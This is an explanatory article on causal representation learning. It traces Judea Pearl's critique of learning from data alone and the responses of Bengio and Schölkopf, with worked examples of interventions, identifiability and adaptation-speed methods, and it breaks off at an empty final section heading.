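# Judea Pearl and deep learning researchers on causal representation learning

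## Pearl's case against learning from data alone, 2017 to 2018

Researchers in causal representation learning, a branch of machine learning, want systems to discover causes and effects from raw inputs such as the pixels of an image. Much of the argument about it goes back to 2017 and 2018, when Judea Pearl argued that a machine cannot come to understand cause and effect by fitting data alone. From about 2019, Yoshua Bengio, Bernhard Schölkopf and other machine learning researchers agreed that their field needed causality, but they wanted systems to learn the causal variables and structure for themselves.

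Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, led work in the 1980s that let machines reason with probabilities. He won the 2011 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for developing a calculus of probabilistic and causal reasoning. By 2018, when Quanta Magazine published the interview *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect*, he had become one of the sharpest critics of artificial intelligence.

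### Structural causal models and the ladder of causation

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each with a function that computes its value from its direct causes and a noise term, which stands for whatever the model leaves out. The model also includes a probability distribution over the noise. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, write each function as v ← f(pa, u), where pa holds the values of the direct causes (the "parents") and u is the noise. They use an arrow instead of an equals sign because the assignment runs one way. Air pressure moves a barometer's needle, for example, but pushing the needle doesn't change the air pressure. The causal graph has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects.

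One of their examples has three recorded variables: whether a patient takes a drug (X), whether the patient survives (Y) and whether the patient has hypertension (Z). A quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to the disease, which nobody records. Hypertension affects 95% of the resistant patients and none of the others. Physicians give the drug to 90% of patients with hypertension and to 10% of the rest. All resistant patients survive if they take the drug, and 70% survive without it. Patients with no resistance all die if they take the drug, and 30% survive without it.

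Pearl's ladder of causation ranks the questions one can ask about such a model. The lowest level is association, or seeing. In the hospital's records, 74% of the patients who took the drug survived, compared with 32% of those who did not, so the drug appears to save lives.

The next level is intervention, or doing. The expression do(X=1) means setting X to 1 from outside. Formally, this replaces the function that computes X with the constant 1 and leaves every other function unchanged, so X no longer depends on its usual causes. If everyone takes the drug, only the resistant quarter survive, so P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 0.25. If nobody takes it, the figure is 0.40. The drug therefore lowers survival on average. The records suggested the opposite because physicians had given it mostly to the patients who would benefit.

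Counterfactuals, or imagining, are at the top. One such question is what share of the patients who died without the drug would have lived had they taken it. Keeping only the noise values compatible with what happened, setting X to 1 and recomputing Y gives about 2%. No experiment can measure this share directly, because nobody can go back and give those patients the drug.

Anyone who knows the full model can compute all three kinds of answer. Researchers usually have only data and partial knowledge, so they need to know whether the quantity they want is identifiable. A quantity is identifiable if every model that fits the available data and satisfies the stated assumptions gives the same value for it.

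### Two models that fit the same observations

Two variables are enough to show how identifiability fails. Let X and Y each be 0 or 1, with P(X=1) = 0.5, P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.8 and P(Y=1 | X=0) = 0.2. These probabilities fit a model in which a fair coin sets X, and Y copies X with a 20% chance of a flip. They fit equally well a model in which a fair coin sets Y, and X copies Y with the same chance of a flip.

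| | X causes Y | Y causes X |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of X=1, Y=1 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 |
| Probability of X=1, Y=0 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Probability of X=0, Y=1 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Probability of X=0, Y=0 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 |
| Probability of Y=1 after do(X=1) | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The models differ only in the last row, where the experimenter sets X to 1. If X causes Y, then Y is 1 in 80% of cases. If Y causes X, the intervention overrides the function that made X depend on Y, and Y is still 1 in 50% of cases.

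More observations of the same kind cannot show which model is correct, because both models predict the same four joint probabilities. A million more cases would only make the estimates of those probabilities more precise. A third model also fits, in which a hidden factor picks the pair of values with the right frequencies and neither variable affects the other. In this model, as in the second, P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) is 0.5. Setting X to 1 in a few hundred cases would show whether the answer is 0.8 or 0.5, but distinguishing the second model from the third would require setting Y instead.

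The same limit applies to Bayesian networks, the probabilistic graphs that Pearl had championed in the 1980s. If their arrows encode only statistical dependence, a network with X → Y and one with Y → X are interchangeable. Bareinboim and colleagues quote Pearl as recalling that he once thought "probabilities could express every aspect of human knowledge, even causality", and that he changed direction when he saw they could not.

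### The critique of machine learning

In December 2017 Pearl spoke at a workshop that followed NIPS (now NeurIPS), a leading machine learning conference. Someone asked afterwards whether deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, is more than glorified curve-fitting. The questioner pointed out that curve-fitting maximises fit, whereas deep learning tries hard to avoid over-fitting, which means learning the accidents of a particular sample. In his written follow-up, *NIPS 2017*, Pearl (2017) answered that whatever one does about over-fitting, "you are still optimizing some property of the observed data", with no reference to the world outside the data. That leaves the system on the lowest level of the ladder. The two-variable example supports his answer. Testing on held-back data is a good check on the estimate of 0.8, but both causal models get the same score, so the test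 can't distinguish between them.

In January 2018, Pearl set out the argument at length in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, a paper for a keynote talk. It describes current learning systems as almost entirely "model-blind", meaning that they tune parameters over a stream of inputs without representing how the world produces those inputs. One of his examples is the question of what will happen if a shop doubles a price. The shop can't answer this from past sales, because customers may react differently than they did when prices rose before.

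Pearl and Mackenzie's newspaper essay *AI Can't Reason Why* (2018) illustrates this with a story. A pricing program finds that a drugstore's past changes in the price of toothpaste did not correlate with sales, so it recommends raising the price. Sales drop. The previous manager had changed prices only when competitors did, so customers had no reason to shop elsewhere. The program estimated the correlation correctly but used it to predict the effect of an intervention.

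*Theoretical Impediments* makes one mathematical claim and one more speculative claim. The mathematical claim is that nobody can infer the effects of interventions from passive observation alone, "regardless of how big the data". The speculative claim is that human-level AI therefore needs a causal model, and for this Pearl relied on analogies. Evolution took millions of years to give eagles superb eyesight, he wrote, while humans built telescopes within about a thousand years because they could manipulate a mental model of their surroundings. Babylonian astronomers predicted the sky better than the Greeks did, but Greek model-building led Eratosthenes to measure the earth. These analogies are suggestive but not much more, so Pearl was about right to introduce the claim with the words "I postulate".

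In place of model-blind learning he proposed what he called an inference engine. It takes in assumptions (a causal graph), a query and data. From the graph and the query it derives a formula that uses only quantities the data can supply, or it reports that the query is not identifiable. His standard illustration has a variable Z that affects both X and Y:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | X, z) P(z)

The formula takes the way Y depends on X within each group defined by Z and averages it over the groups in proportion to their size. In the drug example, suppose an analyst has only the hospital's records but knows that physicians looked at hypertension and nothing else that affects survival. Among patients with hypertension (23.75% of the total), everyone who took the drug survived. Among the rest, about 1.6% of those who took it survived. The weighted average is 0.25, which correctly answers the intervention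 question without an experiment.

All of the causal content came from the analyst's knowledge about the physicians. If the physicians had also been relying on some unrecorded sign of resistance, the records could have looked the same and the formula would have given a wrong answer. Pearl acknowledged that, for the three-variable graph, the data can neither confirm nor refute the assumptions. He still saw a role for deep learning, which is good at estimating the statistical terms in such a formula from sparse data. He concluded in the paper that human-level AI "requires the symbiotic collaboration of data and models", an early form of his later call for hybrid systems.

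A revised version, *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning* (Pearl, 2019), appeared in a computing magazine in March 2019. It kept the reply about over-fitting as a footnote and narrowed the critique. The earlier paper had held that statistical learning systems cannot reason about actions. The new one added "novel" before "actions", which allows that a system might reason about an action whose results it has already seen many times. Pearl also exempted prediction, diagnosis and recognition from the theoretical limits, and those tasks covered most uses of deep learning in 2019. He now described causal understanding as necessary but not sufficient for human-level intelligence.

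The seventh tool is causal discovery, which means inferring the causal graph among variables that are already given. Pearl wrote that, with mild assumptions, an algorithm can narrow down the set of graphs compatible with the data, sometimes far enough to answer causal questions directly. He therefore accepted that machines can learn causal structure, but rejected the idea that they could do so with no causal assumptions and no interventions.

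Kevin Gray, a marketing scientist who debated Pearl in 2018 in KDnuggets' *Statistics, Causality, and What Claims are Difficult to Swallow*, objected on practical grounds. He argued that real problems often involve a vast number of potentially relevant variables, many of them unobserved, and that a diagram with a handful of nodes can badly mislead. This doesn't challenge Pearl's mathematics, but someone still has to supply a correct graph for any complicated problem, and his tools do not remove that difficulty. *Seven Tools* itself warns of substantial errors when the assumed structure is wrong but fits the data as well as the true one.

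### The causal hierarchy theorem

Pearl asserted in his papers that the levels of the ladder are separate and illustrated this with examples. In 2020 Elias Bareinboim, Juan Correa, Duligur Ibeling and Thomas Icard proved a general version, the causal hierarchy theorem. According to the theorem, a higher level almost never "collapses" to a lower one. A higher level collapses for a particular model if every other model that agrees with it on all questions at the lower level also agrees with it on all questions at the higher level. If intervention collapsed to association, one could work out every causal effect from correlations.

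"Almost" here means that the models where any collapse occurs have measure zero, meaning that together they fill no volume in the space of possible models. Each point in this finite-dimensional space represents a class of structural causal models, over a given finite set of variables, that agree on every counterfactual. A model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over the space has probability 0 of being an exception.

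There are exceptions, but only in the step from interventions to counterfactuals. Suppose a fair coin sets X and Y copies X without error. Any model that matches this one on observations and interventions must also make Y an exact copy of X, so it agrees on the counterfactuals too. The step from observations to interventions has no exceptions, as *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) states in a separate proposition. Pearl's argument against learning from passive data concerns this step, so it doesn't need the qualifier "almost".

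The proof builds a rival for any given model. Where the variables depend on one another, the rival makes them all depend only on a single hidden noise term, like the third model of X and Y above. Where they are all independent, it adds a dependence that doesn't appear in the data. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, treatment and recovery are statistically independent in the records, and half of all patients recover. In the rival model, the treatment would cure another quarter of patients, but those patients never receive it, so treating everyone would raise recovery from 50% to 75%.

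Experiments have a similar limit one level up. Suppose a randomised trial finds that half the patients recover with a treatment and half without it. The treatment may do nothing, or it may save half the patients and kill the other half. The trial's results are the same either way, but for a patient who took the treatment and died, the probability of survival without it is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

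One objection to the theorem is that a measure-zero set is negligible only relative to a chosen measure. Another is that nature may not draw its mechanisms at random. Ibeling and Icard answered the first with a version of the theorem that uses topology instead of measure. They also showed that no statistical test, even with data from every possible experiment, could verify an assumption strong enough to yield all counterfactuals from experimental results. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) compared the lengths of the descriptions needed for the two lower levels, observation and intervention. For one family of models with n variables, a description of constant length can cover every observational answer, while the interventional answers take a number of bits that grows with n².

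For machine learning, the theorem means that a system cannot in general answer questions about interventions from observations without further assumptions. Statisticians outside Pearl's circle accept this. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, treat the need for assumptions beyond those of associational analysis as inherent to causal inference. The theorem leaves several ways of learning open, and Bareinboim and colleagues warn in a footnote against reading it as a general impossibility result.

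A learner can intervene. Their own table of the ladder puts reinforcement learning, in which a system acts and sees the consequences, at the level of intervention. Pearl also wrote that children learn the effects of actions through playful manipulation.

A learner can also use changing conditions. *Seven Tools* mentions Pearl and Jin Tian's method of looking for "shocks", local changes in the environment that act as natural interventions. In the two-variable example, suppose a shock changes only the mechanism that sets X, so that X is now 1 in 90% of cases. The share of cases with Y=1 then rises from 50% to 74% if X causes Y, but stays at 50% if Y causes X. The learner still has to assume that the shock changed only that mechanism.

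Alternatively, the assumptions can be built in. Ibeling and Icard note that observations alone determine the whole model if all relationships are linear, the noise does not follow a bell curve and no hidden factor affects two variables at once. A neural network's architecture or training method might build in similar assumptions as part of its inductive bias (whatever makes it prefer some explanations over others that fit equally well). The theorem does not show that any given network lacks them. Pearl's placement of deep learning on the lowest level therefore holds for systems that only observe and assume nothing about causes. Text is a harder case because it includes people's reports of their own experiments, and Pearl changed his view of it in 2023.

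The theorem and Pearl's tools also start from variables that someone has already chosen, such as a drug, a symptom and a death. A camera produces millions of pixel values, and no single pixel value represents a variable of this kind.

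## Bengio and Schölkopf take up causality, 2019 to 2021

Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning researcher at the University of Montreal, wanted machines to find such variables for themselves. In March 2019 he spoke at WHY-19, a symposium at Stanford, the day after Pearl gave the keynote. The organisers built the event around Pearl's ladder of causation, and the programme, AAAI's *Beyond Curve Fitting* (2019), encouraged contributors to state which level their work reached. In his slides, *Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms* (2019), Bengio set deep learning the goal of discovering the causal variables behind raw data and the graph that connects them.

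### What they wanted from causality

Most machine learning theory assumes that training and test examples are "independent and identically distributed" (i.i.d.), meaning that they are drawn independently from the same distribution. Under this assumption, several learning methods provably approach the lowest achievable error as the data grow, but those guarantees no longer apply when conditions change. In *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019), Bernhard Schölkopf, of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, gave the example of a vision system that normally recognises cows but may miss one on a beach, because its training photographs rarely showed cows there.

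Bengio also wanted systems to be able to reuse parts of their knowledge. He argued at Stanford that in a standard neural network, every parameter takes part in every relationship between the variables, so adapting to one change disturbs everything else, and the network can lose what it had learned. In a Turing Award lecture that September, *Deep Learning for AI* (2019), he illustrated the alternative with the example of someone closing their eyes. Every pixel of what they see changes, but a description in terms of objects needs only a small correction.

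His ambitions went beyond robustness. In a later talk, *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2020), he listed abilities that AI systems still lacked, including planning in novel situations and explaining what had happened. These abilities involve the upper levels of Pearl's ladder.

Without the i.i.d. assumption, a learner needs another assumption about how new data relate to its training data, since there is no reason to expect it to succeed on an unrelated distribution. Bengio proposed that a change in conditions usually alters only a few mechanisms, where a mechanism is whatever produces one variable from its direct causes. He reasoned that actions are local in space and time, so an agent can rarely influence many causal variables at once.

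### Adaptation speed as evidence about the arrow

Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, turned the assumption that few mechanisms change into a training signal. If the assumption holds, a learner that represents the true causal mechanisms separately has little to relearn after a change, so the speed of relearning is evidence about the causal structure.

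In the earlier two-variable example, suppose one learner stores the probabilities as X → Y and the other as Y → X. X actually causes Y, and the same shock raises P(X=1) from 0.5 to 0.9.

| Model | Stored probability | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| X → Y | X=1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| X → Y | Y=1 when X=1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| X → Y | Y=1 when X=0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Y → X | Y=1 | 0.5 | 0.74 |
| Y → X | X=1 when Y=1 | 0.8 | about 0.97 |
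| Y → X | X=1 when Y=0 | 0.2 | about 0.69 |

The first learner has to change one number, and the second has to change all three. If each variable has N possible values, the counts are N − 1 and N² − 1, or 9 and 99 when N is ten.

Before the change, both models describe the same joint distribution, so they predict the first new example equally well. Their predictions differ only once the learners start updating. Bengio and colleagues proved that the expected gradient is zero for any mechanism that did not change, provided the learner has already learned it correctly, with the right direct causes. In the example, the two probabilities for Y in the first model therefore do not change, apart from sampling noise. If the learners store each probability as a log-odds, the first small gradient step improves the expected log-likelihood about 1.8 times as much for X → Y as for Y → X.

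To learn the direction, the method keeps a single number γ. The learner's belief that X causes Y is σ(γ) = 1/(1 + e^(−γ)), which runs from 0 to 1 as γ increases. After each change in conditions, both models adapt to a few new examples. L(X→Y) is the product of the probabilities that the first model assigns to those examples along the way, and L(Y→X) is the same for the second. The quantity to minimise, which the paper calls the regret, is

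R = −log[σ(γ) L(X→Y) + (1 − σ(γ)) L(Y→X)]

Its gradient has a simple form:

∂R/∂γ = σ(γ) − σ(γ + Δ), where Δ = log L(X→Y) − log L(Y→X)

If σ(γ) is the probability that X causes Y before the new examples, then by Bayes' rule σ(γ + Δ) is the probability after them. So the gradient is the old probability minus the updated one. With γ = 0 and Δ = 1, it is 0.5 − 0.73 = −0.23, and gradient descent raises γ. Over many changes, σ(γ) goes to 1 if the X → Y model has the higher log-likelihood on average, and otherwise to 0. An inner loop adjusts the models' probabilities and an outer loop adjusts γ, which makes this meta-learning, or learning how to learn. Because σ(γ) varies smoothly, gradient descent can train both γ and the models' probabilities.

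This doesn't contradict Pearl's argument about passive data, because the extra information comes from the changes in conditions and from the assumption that each change is sparse. The learner's data aren't labeled with the mechanism that changed, but they are already sorted into "before" and "after".

### The experiments

All the experiments used synthetic data in which X caused Y. In the first, each variable had ten possible values. Bengio and colleagues trained both models on a large sample, then redrew the distribution of X at random and let the models adapt. They made 100 such changes to each of 100 training distributions, for 10,000 runs in all. The correct model adapted faster. The gap was widest in the first 10 to 20 examples. It eventually closed because either model can fit the new distribution given enough data.

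They then trained γ. With ten values per variable, each episode gave the models 20 new examples and two gradient steps, followed by one update of γ. The belief started at 0.5 and converged to 1 within 500 episodes, and did the same with 100 values per variable. Convergence took 50 to 100 episodes when small neural networks replaced the probability tables and the learner decided separately whether to include each possible arrow. The method also found the right direction for continuous variables, including when Y was a randomly generated curve of X plus noise.

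In the most ambitious experiment, the learner received two mixtures of X and Y, produced by rotating the point (X, Y) through 45 degrees, instead of the variables themselves. An encoder, the part of the system that turns raw inputs into candidate variables, applied another rotation to undo the mixing. At the right angle, its outputs are X and Y, up to order and sign, and the correct arrow adapts faster, as before. If the outputs are equal mixtures of X and Y, neither arrow adapts faster. The learner adjusted the angle and γ together for 1,000 rounds and recovered both the variables and the direction.

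So the same objective can, in principle, find causal variables as well as the direction of causation between them. But this encoder had only one unknown angle to learn. An encoder for photographs may have millions of parameters, and the mixing may not be a rotation. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that they had tried only the simplest possible encoder and called the work a first step.

### When the change affects Y instead

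A more serious limitation is that every experiment changed the cause. The paper noted that the advantage would be smaller if the mechanism producing the effect, Y, changed instead. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020) showed that the advantage can reverse. After an intervention on the cause, the wrong model starts at least K times as far from its new optimum as the correct one (in squared distance), where K is the number of values each variable can take. The wrong model may start closer if the intervention is on the effect.

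The two-variable example is such a case. Suppose someone sets Y to 1 in 90% of cases, whatever X is. The correct model has to move two numbers, from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.9. The reverse model has to move three: P(Y=1) from 0.5 to 0.9, and the two probabilities for X from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.5. Yet the reverse model's total adjustment is smaller on the log-odds scale, and its first small gradient step brings nearly twice the improvement, so adaptation speed would favour the wrong arrow. Counting the numbers that change is therefore only a rough guide, and the method requires some assurance about where the changes occur.

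One remedy is to infer which variable each change affected. In his 2020 talk, Bengio described a later method, developed with Nan Rosemary Ke, Schölkopf and others, which fits neural networks to observational data and then scores possible causal graphs on data collected after interventions. Given enough interventions, it recovered small graphs perfectly without information about what the interventions were, and inferring the intervention made it faster. It recovered larger benchmark graphs only partially. The researchers had supplied the variables, so this was causal discovery rather than causal representation learning.

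### Schölkopf and independent causal mechanisms

Schölkopf had come to the subject earlier. He was known for work on kernel methods, an older family of learning algorithms, and he credited Pearl and several collaborators with shaping his understanding of causality. Around 2009 or 2010 he became interested in a story, probably a legend, about a neural network that seemed to classify tanks but had instead learned to detect the weather or the time of day. He hoped that a classifier built on causal mechanisms would avoid this mistake. He presented the resulting ideas in a lecture at NIPS, and Pearl responded to the video with the words "A miracle" in an email to him in March 2012.

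The central idea is the principle of independent causal mechanisms, which holds that separate mechanisms generate a system's variables. Under this principle, changing one mechanism doesn't change the others, and knowing one gives no information about the others. The variables themselves can still be statistically dependent, as a cause and its effect usually are.

Schölkopf's standard example is the altitude and average temperature of weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The two countries have different distributions of altitude, so their joint distributions differ. But temperature depends on altitude in roughly the same way in both, because the physics is the same. A model that stores P(altitude) and P(temperature given altitude) can therefore reuse the second part in the other country, while neither P(temperature) nor P(altitude given temperature) transfers as well.

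The principle also led to a prediction about semi-supervised learning, in which a system learns to predict Y from X using some labelled pairs and many extra examples of X alone. If X causes Y, the distribution of X contains no information about the mechanism that produces Y, so the extra examples should not help, though they may if Y causes X. Schölkopf and his collaborators found that the results of published benchmark studies agreed with this prediction. This is better evidence than the altitude example because they made the prediction before looking at the benchmarks. But it tests the principle on only one kind of task, and the principle has exceptions. For instance, a virtual-reality headset adjusts the scene to the viewer's head position, so the objects the viewer sees are no longer independent of the viewpoint.

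In a footnote, Schölkopf responded to the objection that nobody can infer causes from data without assumptions. He wrote that the same is true of ordinary learning from finite data, which is consistent with Pearl's theorems. Pearl and Schölkopf still disagreed about who should supply the assumptions and how specific they need to be. Schölkopf preferred learning partly for biological reasons. In *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022) pointed out that animals acquire both their representations and their rules through evolution and learning, without a programmer to write them down.

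### The 2021 research programme

Bengio, Schölkopf and five co-authors set out the joint programme in a journal article of May 2021. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Causal Representation Learning*, defined the problem as discovering high-level causal variables from low-level observations. They wrote the observation as

image = G(S₁, …, Sₙ)

where the S's are the unknown causal variables and G is an unknown, non-linear function that turns them into pixels. The variables themselves follow a structural causal model. The learner has to work back from the pixels to the variables and to the relations between them. The authors thought full recovery would often be unreasonable to expect, and that the right level of detail depends on the task. A robot that moves cups may need a variable for each cup's position but not for the position of each handle.

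In one design they describe, an encoder compresses the image into a few noise terms. A set of learned functions then computes the causal variables from that noise, and a decoder turns the variables back into an image. Training penalises the difference between the original and the reconstruction. On i.i.d. data this is not enough to identify the causal variables, because infinitely many choices of hidden variables reproduce the images equally well. This is the two-arrow problem again, except that here the variables are unknown too.

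"Toward Causal Representation Learning" proposed choosing among these solutions by using the independence of mechanisms and a consequence of it called the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis. The hypothesis holds that small changes in a distribution "tend to manifest themselves in a sparse or local way" when the system is described by its causal mechanisms. In the paper's example, a robot hand moves one finger, a cube falls, and many pixels change. In a causal description, the intervention affects only the finger's position, and the cube's fall follows from a mechanism that has not changed. A learner can therefore prefer representations in which changes look sparse.

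The authors compared four kinds of model by what each can do:

| Model | Predicts in unchanged conditions | Predicts after a shift or intervention | Answers counterfactuals | Gives physical insight | Learnable from data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical (usually differential equations) | yes | yes | yes | yes | ? |
| Structural causal model | yes | yes | yes | ? | ? |
| Causal graph with probabilities | yes | yes | no | ? | ? |
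| Statistical | yes | no | no | no | yes |

The first three abilities roughly match the levels of Pearl's ladder. The last column shows what the programme was trying to change. Human experts usually have to devise physical models, while statistical models are easy to learn but fail when conditions change. The researchers wanted methods that learn the causal models in the middle rows from data, "replacing expert knowledge with weak and generic assumptions".

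The proposed assumptions are generic. They don't refer to drugs, prices or physicians, so they could apply in any domain. It is less clear that they are weak, because the learner needs data from several different conditions, and the changes between those conditions have to be sparse. A financial crisis, by contrast, might alter many economic mechanisms at once. The researchers also noted that the variables a system can recover depend on which shifts and interventions it observes.

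They considered the obvious objection that a huge model trained on enough interventions could generalise to the rest. They granted that bigger models with bigger datasets could often beat benchmarks that test performance under changed conditions. But they answered that nobody can verify in advance that the training data are diverse enough, so the error on an unseen change could still be arbitrarily large. They added that when the causal assumptions are true, a learner that uses them should do better than one that doesn't. This is reasonable, but they offered no experiment comparing the two approaches at scale. They also left for future work the study of inductive biases that existing networks already have.

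The article expands Schölkopf's 2019 paper and reuses some of its text. Its formal language is largely Pearl's, and Schölkopf and colleagues thank him in the acknowledgements for discussions. The idea of learning from changing conditions also had precedents in Pearl's work. The article quotes Pearl's earlier suggestion that causal discovery may work best in long-term studies "conducted under slightly varying conditions".

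The article is a review and a research agenda, and it doesn't demonstrate a system that learns causal variables from realistic images. One of the applications it describes relied on a causal structure that people had worked out themselves. Schölkopf and astronomers at New York University noticed that the Kepler space telescope recorded similar noise for stars light years apart. The stars could not be affecting one another, so the instrument had to be the common cause. The researchers predicted each star's measurements from those of other stars and subtracted the prediction, which removed much of the instrument's influence. This led to 36 candidate planets, of which astronomers later validated 21. The article left it to future research to provide "compelling evidence" that learned causal models have an advantage over statistical ones on real-world tasks.

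## Pearl's replies and his common ground with Gary Marcus, 2018 to 2021

Bengio had called for work on causality four months before his Stanford talk, in an interview with MIT Technology Review that Mila's *Yoshua Bengio, one of the fathers of AI is worried* (2018) dates to 20 November 2018. The interview's introduction was about an AI arms race and access to the technology in poorer countries, but Bengio also said he wanted to extend deep learning to "things like reasoning, learning causality, and exploring the world". This remark helped to start a public argument.

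Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University and a frequent critic of deep learning, tweeted the interview with approval. He thought Bengio was moving towards his own position. In 2012 Marcus had written that deep learning lacked ways of representing causal relationships, such as those between diseases and their symptoms. He described the responses to his tweet in *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (Nautilus, 2018). Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied that Marcus hated deep learning and had no right to criticise it because he didn't develop algorithms. Marcus rejected both points. Other well-known researchers, including Pearl, joined in.

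Bengio's comments on causality therefore played a part in the argument. The Next Web guessed that a new book of interviews with AI researchers had prompted it, but Marcus, who sent the first tweet, is a better source on what started it. On 27 November he called it a debate on "AI, causality & deep learning". Most of it was about whether deep learning could lead to general intelligence by itself. LeCun accepted that something was missing and maintained that deep learning would be part of the solution. Marcus also wanted to keep deep learning, but as one tool among several. Both accounts name Pearl as a participant without quoting him, so they don't show whether he took Marcus's side.

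In October 2019 Pearl told WIRED that Bengio's ideas impressed him, though he had not studied them closely, according to the copy of the article on cur.at. He responded to the learning programme in detail in 2020.

### Three arguments against radical empiricism

In July 2020 Pearl published a blog post, *Radical Empiricism and Machine Learning Research*, in response to a lecture he had attended. The speaker had claimed that all knowledge comes from observed data, either through direct experience or through experience passed on by culture and genes. Pearl wrote that, taken to extremes, this view suggests starting with a neural network as simple as an amoeba, letting it interact with the world and mutate, and waiting for an Einstein. He called the philosophy radical empiricism. He allowed that it may describe evolution correctly, but thought it "a bad strategy for machine learning research".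 He argued that learning should combine data with man-made models of how the world generates the data. His three reasons were expediency, transparency and explainability.

The argument from expediency is that evolution is too slow. When Covid-19 broke out, the data were sparse and unreliable, and people had to interpret them quickly using existing models of how epidemics spread. Prior models also help researchers choose experiments, since choosing well requires some idea of what each experiment might show. These are good reasons to use existing knowledge, but they don't show that a learner without it would fail.

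Transparency concerns the form in which a system stores what it has learned. Even knowledge that evolved from raw data must end up in some representation, or the system would have to repeat the discovery for every new question. Some representations can be used to answer questions that others can't. The causal hierarchy theorem makes this the best supported of the three arguments. But the argument only limits what the finished representation can be, and a system might still learn a suitable one by itself.

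Explainability concerns the people who use the results, who want to evaluate policies, make decisions and assign blame, and who think about these things in terms of cause and effect. Pearl concluded that machine learning researchers must know the language of causation whatever methods they use. A system could perhaps reason in some other form and translate its conclusions for users, but that form would still have to contain the causal information.

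### The emails of August 2020

Bengio, who had recently invited Pearl to a workshop on causality, responded by email on 3 August. He agreed that combining data with man-made models makes sense for a scientist who already knows a lot about the structure of a problem. But he was interested in other cases, such as a baby who learns about the world before she can acquire much formal knowledge, or a chimpanzee that develops an intuitive understanding of cause and effect. He also wanted to build robots that learn without human theories, and AI systems that discover theories humans can't provide.

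In all these cases, Bengio wrote, the learner has to discover statistical and causal knowledge together, presumably from observations that include the effects of interventions by itself or other agents. He still called these observations data, "just of a richer kind" than purely statistical models use. He admitted that ignoring existing knowledge may seem silly. However, that knowledge is sometimes wrong or incomplete, and relying on it doesn't explain how animals and infants manage without language. He also hoped that researchers would find the principles of learning sooner by working on the harder problem.

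Pearl replied the next day that Bengio had addressed only the argument from expediency. He said causal modelling supplies both knowledge about particular domains and a domain-independent "template" to hold that knowledge. He argued that a baby and a chimpanzee exposed to the same stimuli, including "playful manipulations", will come to understand the world differently because the baby is born with a richer template, one with more blanks to fill in. As evidence, he cited the psychologist Alison Gopnik's finding that babies show more curiosity that isn't directed at a reward. The finding fits his explanation but hardly tests it, since babies and chimpanzees differ in many other ways.

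In Pearl's view, causal modelling provides a concrete version of this template. He urged every machine learning researcher to study the template's mathematical properties, whether they get it from an expert or discover it from "invariant features of the data". He wrote that it is nearly impossible to find a needle in a haystack without having seen a needle before, and that most machine learning researchers had never seen one.

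Bengio agreed in a reply later that day. He wrote that he would place what Pearl called a template in the machine learning category of "inductive biases", which can be fairly general and help a system learn efficiently.

### Template and inductive bias

Bengio was right that the template is an inductive bias. A learner with it will look for a causal model where another learner might stop at a table of probabilities that fits the same data. But many inductive biases have nothing to do with causes. Convolution, a standard design for image recognition, builds in the assumption that an object looks the same wherever it appears in a picture. This bias is very useful, but it gives the network no way to represent do(X=1).

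The template also isn't enough to choose between causal models, since both directions of the arrow in the two-variable example fit it. Bengio's 2019 method could choose between them because it also assumed that changes in conditions affect few mechanisms. The template lets a learner express causal questions, but the learner needs further assumptions to answer them. The term "inductive bias" covers both the template and those assumptions, so Bengio's reply obscured a real difference between them.

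Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, used a more precise vocabulary for this, treating cognition as a function of innate algorithms, innate formats for representing the world, innate knowledge, and experience. He applied these categories to AlphaGo Zero, which its developers at DeepMind described as learning Go from a blank slate, and pointed out that they had built in a good deal. The table extends his categories to Pearl's and Bengio's proposals. Some placements are debatable, and Pearl's domain knowledge comes from people and is not innate.

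| | AlphaGo Zero | Pearl | Bengio's 2019 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Tree search | Rules for deriving the effects of interventions | Gradient descent that rewards fast adaptation |
| Format | The board and the rules of Go | Structural causal model | One model for each direction of the arrow |
| Knowledge | The board's symmetry | What people already know about the domain | Changes affect few mechanisms |
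| Experience | Games against itself | Observation and playful manipulation | Data from before and after each change |

Pearl's template is mainly a format, whereas Bengio's assumption that changes are sparse is very general knowledge. Bengio's method had both, because its two candidate models were already small causal models.

Bengio and Pearl agreed that a learner needs prior structure and that interventions provide information that passive observation lacks. But Pearl wanted systems to get the rest of their structure from what scientists already know, while Bengio wanted to study learners that couldn't rely on that knowledge. It was also unclear whether the structure has to be explicit. An inductive bias can be an unwritten side effect of a network's design or training, but researchers can only study the mathematical properties of a structure that someone has stated.

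Researchers who later studied adaptation speed found, by comparing explicit causal models, that Bengio's method can favour the wrong causal direction when a change affects Y instead of X. This supports Pearl's advice to researchers, but it doesn't prove that the machine itself needs an explicit template.

### Which field should guide the other

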